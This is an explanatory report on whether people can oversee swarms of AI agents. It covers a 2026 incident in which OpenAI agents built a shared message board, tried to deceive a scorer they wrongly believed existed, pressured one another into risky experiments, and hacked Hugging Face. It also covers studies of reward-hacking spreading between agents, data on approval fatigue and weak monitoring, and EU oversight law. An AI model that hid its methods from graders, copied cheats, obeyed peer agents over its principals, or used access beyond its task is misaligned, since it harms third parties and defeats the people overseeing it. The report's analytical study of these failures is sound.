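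Chen and colleagues suggest that their experiment shows under what conditions a swarm could steer a group. But it is a poor guide to politics, because they paid people to match their partners, and voters earn nothing by agreeing with a stranger's post. Song and colleagues' discussions are closer to politics, since three agents swayed people who were not rewarded for agreeing. However, those participants knew they were talking to AIs, and might have responded differently if they had believed the agents were three neighbours.

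AI writing help can also distort how public opinion looks, even when nobody intends to deceive. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions, even when they knew about the distortions. In another test with 8,798 readers, AI-written text was more persuasive when it distorted more. If many members of a forum use such help, people with mild views could look like a crowd with firm ones, though this is an inference from single paragraphs to a whole forum.

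### A simulation with no people in it

Astobiza (2025) makes the broadest claim about agents and human judgment, based on a computer simulation in *Do AI agents trump human agency?* In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, his account of the work for general readers, he writes that as artificial agents get better at aligning and optimising, "the space for distinctively human agency begins to shrink". He links this to AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's "obsolescence regime", in which AI systems gradually displace human judgment.

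The simulated agents follow simple rules, and none of them represents a person or runs on a language model. They come in four types: cooperators, defectors who pursue their own gain, free riders who exploit the others' efforts, and "super-reciprocators" who amplify cooperation. Astobiza varied conditions such as crowding, stress and the supply of resources. Sparse populations reached agreement, while crowded ones broke into competing groups. Cooperation lasted only when resources exceeded a threshold.

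Drawing conclusions about human agency from the simulation requires assuming that the four types behave like real AI systems, and that similar behaviour among simulated agents corresponds to the "alignment" that AI developers aim for, which usually means that a system does what people want. It also requires assuming that less variety among agents leaves less room for people. The simulation tests none of these assumptions. In reality, identical agents could leave every decision to people or none, depending on who has the authority to approve the agents' actions.

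The results don't fit the conclusion very well either. Astobiza writes that agents under high stress became stable by "abandoning individuality", but their alignment score stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in every condition, which he describes as partial agreement. He also warns in the abstract against mistaking the patterns for intelligence or understanding.

Astobiza's real-life example is hiring software that filters applicants before a person sees them. This is a better reason for concern than the simulation, because an employer can lose the chance to judge applicants the software removes. A simulation of that process would need a recruiter who can disagree with the software, a rule for when the recruiter defers to it, and a record of which decision took effect.

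## Can a group of agents put its own rules in place of human instructions?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a security test, and nothing in their instructions authorised the attack. The agents assigned one another work, obeyed one another's stop signals and asked one another for permission. To that extent, the group's rules replaced the instructions people had given. But the agents were still pursuing the goal people had set, a passing score on the test, and their rules were mostly about how to get it.

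### From a call for help to 1,200 agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that weakness. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

After several hours, one agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so well under a tenth of them used this message board.

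The agents that did were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's own report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators can't rule out that some of the agents doing the analysis were deceptive.

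OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the conclusions about why agents acted as they did.

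### A shared aim built on a mistake

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, and they could apparently have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check.

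So hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool an inspector that didn't exist. About 95% of them ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they relied on the same paper. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the inspector existed, as it would be in any group of similar agents with a shared source.

The mistake also gave agents with different tasks a common aim, because a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped them all, while solving one task would have helped only the agents assigned to it. Agents that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. They also needed a way to hide that they had seen it.

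### How one agent came to assign the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget for working on it. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The new agent reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to divide up the work. Other agents accepted its assignments, although no person or vote had put it in charge.

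It sent hundreds of these. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it wrote about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. It was therefore an influential coordinator, though no single agent commanded the whole group.

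The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to carry out experiments that might end their own runs. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay. Another pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that the first agent was poisoned anyway and the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and seems to have gone ahead.

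Such sacrifices look smaller from the agents' point of view, because many volunteers thought they had already failed. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment removed its own experiment shortly before submitting, after deciding the danger to its score outweighed the benefit. But if the check they feared didn't exist, the volunteers did have something to lose, and other agents used a false premise to persuade them to give it up.

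### The rules of the board

The agents shared tools and files, so they needed ways to avoid spoiling one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan and STOP to end an activity. They also named an "owner" for some shared resources.

One team needed a file for its cheating, and only the file's owner was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

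The rules did not always work well. One agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan, waited about 40 seconds and took the silence as consent. Others ignored HOLDs. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signature it apparently hadn't checked.

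The board's rules took the place of human authority most clearly in two cases. In the first, an agent that had obtained access to a cloud service noted, in the investigators' paraphrase, that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit its use. The agent seems to have treated the lack of objections from other agents as permission. In the second, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto prevented a further harm, but neither agent asked a human, and both took part in the hacking.

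### Why agents joined, and how few objected

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about the imagined scorer. It spread quickly on 11 July, after one agent found a way into the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

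Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents list the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The motives included information about the scorer for 97 agents, a solution or records of other attempts at a task for 89, an assignment or division of labour for 25, and help for peers or the group for 21. The investigators did not check this classification carefully, but it suggests that most agents expected to benefit themselves.

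Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Nobody knows how many agents recognised it, because the investigators checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. They found that this recognition rarely changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

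A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered warning people, but none that did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents posted warnings on the message board, where only other agents would normally read them. A clear way to contact staff might have helped the few agents that thought of warning people, but most never considered warning anyone.

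### What staff saw

People had several chances to stop the group before the attack, as OpenAI's chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an improvised board used in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
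| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents start the new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them with the attack |

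OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The attack was an override because it took effect without a decision by the people responsible for the agents. But people had decided in June to let agents continue after staff found them coordinating. People also don't seem to have deliberately ended most of the activity. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know which.

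### When one agent's shortcut becomes everyone's

We can't tell from the incident how much the agents copied one another, because they also shared a model, a goal and a false belief. Vaid (2026) tested copying at Harvard Business School in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

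Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The rules forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore always act honestly, but could not pass the tests that way. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labeled in most conditions as "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

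In Vaid's study, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, that produced their own records. Vaid did not randomly assign which agents saw a cheat. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents will cheat more on them in both the first round and the next, even if no agent copies another.

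Another experiment avoids this problem because Vaid planted the records. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example caused a large increase in cheating in all three models. For gpt-5.6-luna the increase was about 50 percentage points, not 90, because many of its agents already cheated without an example.

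One sentence in the instructions probably explains much of that. It said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, which implied that the system would not enforce the ban on cheating, though the ban still applied. Among agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show agents a method that works. Vaid's results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat if it stays in a shared record.

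Objections helped most when they came early. In teams whose record had no labels, cheating fell from 64% to 21% when an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. The few agents that objected to the Hugging Face attack did so when hundreds of others were already involved, though the attack had no official label marking it as approved.

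The effect also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

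Agents' talk of group norms is weaker evidence than their behaviour, because an agent can cite a norm on the basis of one message. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one agent in each of 140 teams played a rule-breaker. Some of the other agents then described cheating as "the team norm" or part of "the team culture". But these other agents posted in the chat in only nine teams, and none of them agreed with the rule-breaker there. There was no clear sign that they spread cheating among themselves.

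### A tribe, a civilisation or a broken test?

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme readings of the July incident. In one, the agents founded a primitive machine civilisation. In the other, OpenAI had an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software and an irresponsible test.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, is closer to the first reading. He argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm, such as ants or starlings, react to their neighbours, while members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and build institutions that outlast individuals. The handover of notes, the vetoes and the signed messages do fit a tribe better than a swarm.

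Morris goes too far when he writes that this behaviour "emerged spontaneously". OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its reviews of past training also found that agents had sometimes worked together through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. The model had therefore already practised some of what looked like a new culture during training. Morris also compares the agents' tampering with their records to the way communities manage their reputation, but Wijk and colleagues found that the tampering was aimed almost entirely at the automated scorer, with very little sign of attempts to fool people.

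The civilisation story has similar problems. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes a podcast's account of three consecutive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. They were hardly secret, since staff had seen message boards in May and June without understanding their importance.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that people should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm. Agents in the incident referred to a "collective", and at least one gave obedience to it as a reason to take a risk. The study of rule-breaking peers is a reason for caution here too, because what an agent says doesn't prove that the group caused its action.

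OpenAI offers a more ordinary explanation, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. The 93% figure supports this. So does a later OpenAI experiment, which found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

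Broken tasks explain why agents began to look for a way around the rules, but not why over 90% of the experienced board users joined an attack on another company. It is also doubtful that "outlier" is the right word, since agents had been building message boards since May. OpenAI itself found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid in ordinary work, because people often ask for things that can't be done with the means they allow.

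Cotra's conclusion is much more alarming than that of the report she co-wrote, and she stresses that it is her personal view. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company. The agents in this incident made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might try harder.

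The incident supports her concern about scale and cooperation more than it supports the forecast. The group never found a general way past the scorer, misunderstood how it worked and lost most of its coordinators at once. A lasting takeover would require agents to pursue an aim beyond their assigned tasks. In July their common aim was only to pass a test, though they still did real damage to Hugging Face.

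Others want to change the systems that agents share, whatever the agents' motives. AI Frontiers presents proposals from an August 2026 workshop of 25 specialists, including identity codes that would link an agent to an accountable organisation. With such codes, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents were attacking it. The codes would have helped less inside OpenAI, where staff already knew in June whose agents were using the message board.

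## Can a person stay in charge of a swarm?

Nobody can read everything a large swarm does. A person may still control it by approving only the most serious decisions, checking a sample of its actions or stopping the run, but each method depends on how much people can review and how well. Recent tests suggest that people who approve an agent's actions one by one miss most of the dangerous ones.

### How much one person can review

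Suppose 1,000 agents each raise six decisions an hour, and a person needs one minute to review each decision. Each hour's 6,000 decisions would take 100 hours to review, so keeping up would require 100 people working without a break.

A single reviewer could check 60 of the 6,000, or 1%. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of catching at least one harmful action is

P = 1 − (1 − sq)ᵇ,

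where s is the share of actions checked, q is the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful action on seeing it, and b is the number of harmful actions. With 50 harmful actions, a reviewer who recognises all of them has a 39% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer recognises 70% of those seen, the chance is 30%.

Sampling is much better at revealing a common problem than at preventing a rare one. A team that checked about 6% of the actions would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50 harmful ones. If only one action were harmful, the team would have to check 95% of the actions to have the same chance of seeing it.

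### Loss of practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in her paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators then get little practice at the ordinary work but must handle the rare cases the machine can't. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than they did before automation.

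A grants officer who used to assess 500 applications a year might see only the 20 that a group of agents cannot settle. Those would be the hardest, and the officer would no longer read the ordinary applications that show what a typical one looks like.

People who rely on automation can stop paying attention long before they lose their skills. In a 2005 study, experienced air-traffic controllers worked in a simulation with a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had looked for conflicts themselves. They could hardly have lost their skills in one session, so they had probably stopped following the traffic closely.

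A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skill can fade too. They looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious spots, and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so different patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

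In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to agents, because supervising them wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Some of the evidence they cite is weak. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but lower connectivity during an easier task doesn't show that they lost any skill.

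### What reviewers let through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for a coding agent. One asks its user for permission five times, while the other also asks about routine actions. A dangerous action is more likely to get past the second guard, although most people would call that guard safer. By the three-hundredth request, its user is tired and used to clicking "Approve".

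Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind of fatigue. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

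The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest, which would make fatigue look worse than it is. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default and wanted agents to run longer without interruption. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for how many safe commands the testers and the check wrongly refused. Still, 13.6% is low enough that these objections are unlikely to overturn the basic finding.

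In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, though some probably reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because it is dangerous.

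Agents' requests for approval often don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The study collected only failures, so it can't show how often user review prevents them.

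Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses how little interruptions increased. These figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

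Frequent approval is also not a reliable sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train models on those approvals, the models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. They don't show that this has happened.

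### Choosing what to review

In the example with 1,000 agents, the main forms of control would compare as follows, if 1% of decisions are high-stakes:

| Form of control | Reviews per hour | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 6,000 | Any harm a reviewer recognises | Needs 100 reviewers, whose attention fades |
| Approve high-stakes actions | 60 | Harm from actions marked as high-stakes | Misses harm from actions marked as routine |
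| Check a random 1% afterwards | 60 | Repetition of common problems | Comes too late for the actions checked |
| Stop the whole run | None until an alarm | Further harm | Someone must notice and be willing to stop it |

Approving only high-stakes actions is the most attractive of these options for a single reviewer, and even Anthropic still advises people to review major changes to live systems themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that low-risk actions should proceed automatically, risky ones should need approval, and some should be impossible. But someone has to sort the actions, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to harm. The message board behind the July attack began with one agent asking others for ideas, a message that would probably count as routine.

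A person with the power to stop a run may use it too late or decide not to use it. If they take five minutes to notice a problem and react, a swarm making 6,000 decisions an hour will make 500 more in that time. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents coordinating and advised that the run could continue.

Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop it from pursuing the same aim. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a person denies a request. That is useful if the person objects only to the method, but not if they object to the aim. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

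The forms of control work better together because each misses something. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three practices for supervising agents: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Auditing alone would be risky because, as Passi and Singh note, agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone looks.

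### Is ten agents the limit?

Some critics would limit the size of the swarm instead. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a human can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He writes that no person or group of people could keep track of more than that, so large swarms should be illegal.

Davenport gives no measurement to support the number. How many agents one person can follow depends on how often they need a decision and how long each decision takes:

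N = 60/(d × t),

where d is the number of decisions per agent per hour and t is the time per decision in minutes. With six decisions an hour at one minute each, N happens to be exactly ten. If each agent needed one decision an hour, a person could follow 60 agents, and if each needed one a minute, a person could follow only one.

There is also evidence that the limit can be much higher when people don't need to approve each action. In field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person commanded more than 100 robots. According to Oregon State University, commanders chose a "play" for the swarm, as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments instead of driving each vehicle. Commanders were often overloaded but still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that the overload came more from devising new tactics and reassigning tasks than from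 the number of robots. But the exercises measured mission success, so they don't show whether a commander would have noticed a robot doing something harmful.

Oversight can also fail with a single agent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were supervising one coding agent, and 86% of them approved the dangerous command.

Davenport's examples include the attack on Hugging Face and several other break-ins by OpenAI's agents. They show that large swarms can do serious damage, but not that the damage begins at a particular size. They also don't test his explanation, because no one at OpenAI was overwhelmed while trying to approve each action.

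His broader point is harder to dismiss. Ten agents have 90 possible one-way links between them for a person to follow, and 1,000 agents have almost a million. Reliably checking the final result only partly solves this problem. In the Navier–Stokes run, a proof could establish that the answer was right, but Davenport notes that OpenAI could not rule out that its agents had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. A ban on large swarms would have prevented any such access, but it would also have prevented the proof.

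### How to make review real

A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agents' advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The record also lets an organisation check how often reviewers change their minds and whether they were right to do so.

But judging first doesn't stop people from deferring to AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered before they saw any advice, and most of those who were right still switched when three AIs unanimously contradicted them. It also doesn't remove a bias that people have already learned, since Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards a program's bias in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without agents, so an organisation could do it only for a small share of decisions.

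Reviewers could also see where the agents' agreement comes from. If 20 of 20 agents recommend rejection, a screen could show that they all ran on the same model, read the same outdated web page and had access to one another's answers. A reviewer would then know to check that page instead of counting votes. People need this help because they otherwise judge independence by an agent's tone and style, as Lee and Lee's participants did. The software should record the sources itself, because an agent's account of what it relied on may be wrong. Even an accurate record would show only that the agents might share an error, not whether they do.

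Friction means making approval slightly harder at important moments. A system might prompt the reviewer to name the assumption behind an approval, or require them to choose between several options instead of accepting one. Friction on every action would only add to fatigue, so it has to be rare. Previewing which files an action will change may also help, but it might only make people more confident. *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for future research.

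Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measures that don't depend on a tired person's judgment in the moment. Organisations can plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They can rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving an output. They also need to allow time for all this. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervision demanding even when agents reduced their overall workload.

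These measures have drawbacks. Measuring how long reviewers take or how many errors they miss is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may start working to improve their score instead of their judgment. Early evidence also suggests that people like systems less when those systems discourage overreliance. Some critics expect people to adapt to agents without such measures, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent has them authorise actions in a plan already under way.

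### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess whether people can repay a loan. Many coding agents fall outside this category, so the rule would not cover every swarm.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

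The article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness is a weak protection. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who had read a warning that AI makes mistakes followed its bad advice almost as often as people who had not. The article also sets no maximum number of decisions per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company could therefore give one person the power to stop 1,000 agents without knowing whether that person would notice when to use it.

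These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit. The date for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

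### When a human veto improves results

A veto prevents some harmful actions but also blocks some harmless ones. Suppose people reviewed all 6,000 decisions in the example, 50 of which are harmful. If they caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and refused 3% of the harmless ones, they would stop about 7 harmful actions and 179 harmless ones. Not counting the reviewers' pay, the veto would be worthwhile only if a harmful action did at least 26 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. If they caught 70% of the harmful actions, that ratio would fall to about five. Preventing the deletion of a customer database would easily justify the veto at either catch rate, but preventing a badly worded email might not.

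In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

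A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as reviewers do. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and none involved people supervising swarms.

In Anthropic's 2026 test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If either the check or the testers could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943 between them, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands the check missed.

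A human veto is more useful when the reviewer knows something the agents don't. For example, a grants officer who phones a farmer may learn that a missing document is in the post, and so can add more than an officer who reads only the agents' summary and the same file they read.

### Should people hand decisions over?

If AI makes better decisions than people in some area, keeping a human in charge of those decisions may seem wrong. AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

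Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured letting AI decide when people's lives or safety depend on the outcome. But Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Other AI leaders objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have agency over the future. Critics worry that each transfer of power makes the next one easier, until people have lost control of their future.

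Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused the Axios report of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wants limits on automation in some cases, such as when AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

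The two sides are closer than they seem from their quarrel. Both say people should keep control of society, and both companies sell agents that complete increasingly long tasks. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best for decisions whose results everyone would measure the same way. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so we can count crashes and compare. People disagree about whether a farm grant should favour small farms or high yields, and measuring accuracy can't settle that disagreement. Anthropic's test is a good reason to let software screen routine commands, but it doesn't show that software should choose the aims.

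A swarm can blur Amodei's useful distinction between tasks and government. Each decision on a grant application is a task. But if agents make 50,000 such decisions using the same unwritten preference, they have in effect set a farming policy, even though nobody asked them to govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Officials in that position could still have the legal power to reverse the policy but not know it exists.

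## Does controlling how agents communicate reduce shared bias?

Limits on communication can keep agents from strengthening one another's biases, but they can't remove a bias that every agent already has. In one test by Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents this similar can make the same choice without copying one another. An outside check can catch errors that all the agents share, but few tasks have one.

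### A vote or a debate?

The simplest measure is to have each agent answer before it reads any other agent's answer, and then take a vote. This prevents agents from copying an early mistake.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared such votes with debates. In each debate, five copies of a small model read one another's answers, revised their own over several rounds, and then voted. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions.

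| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
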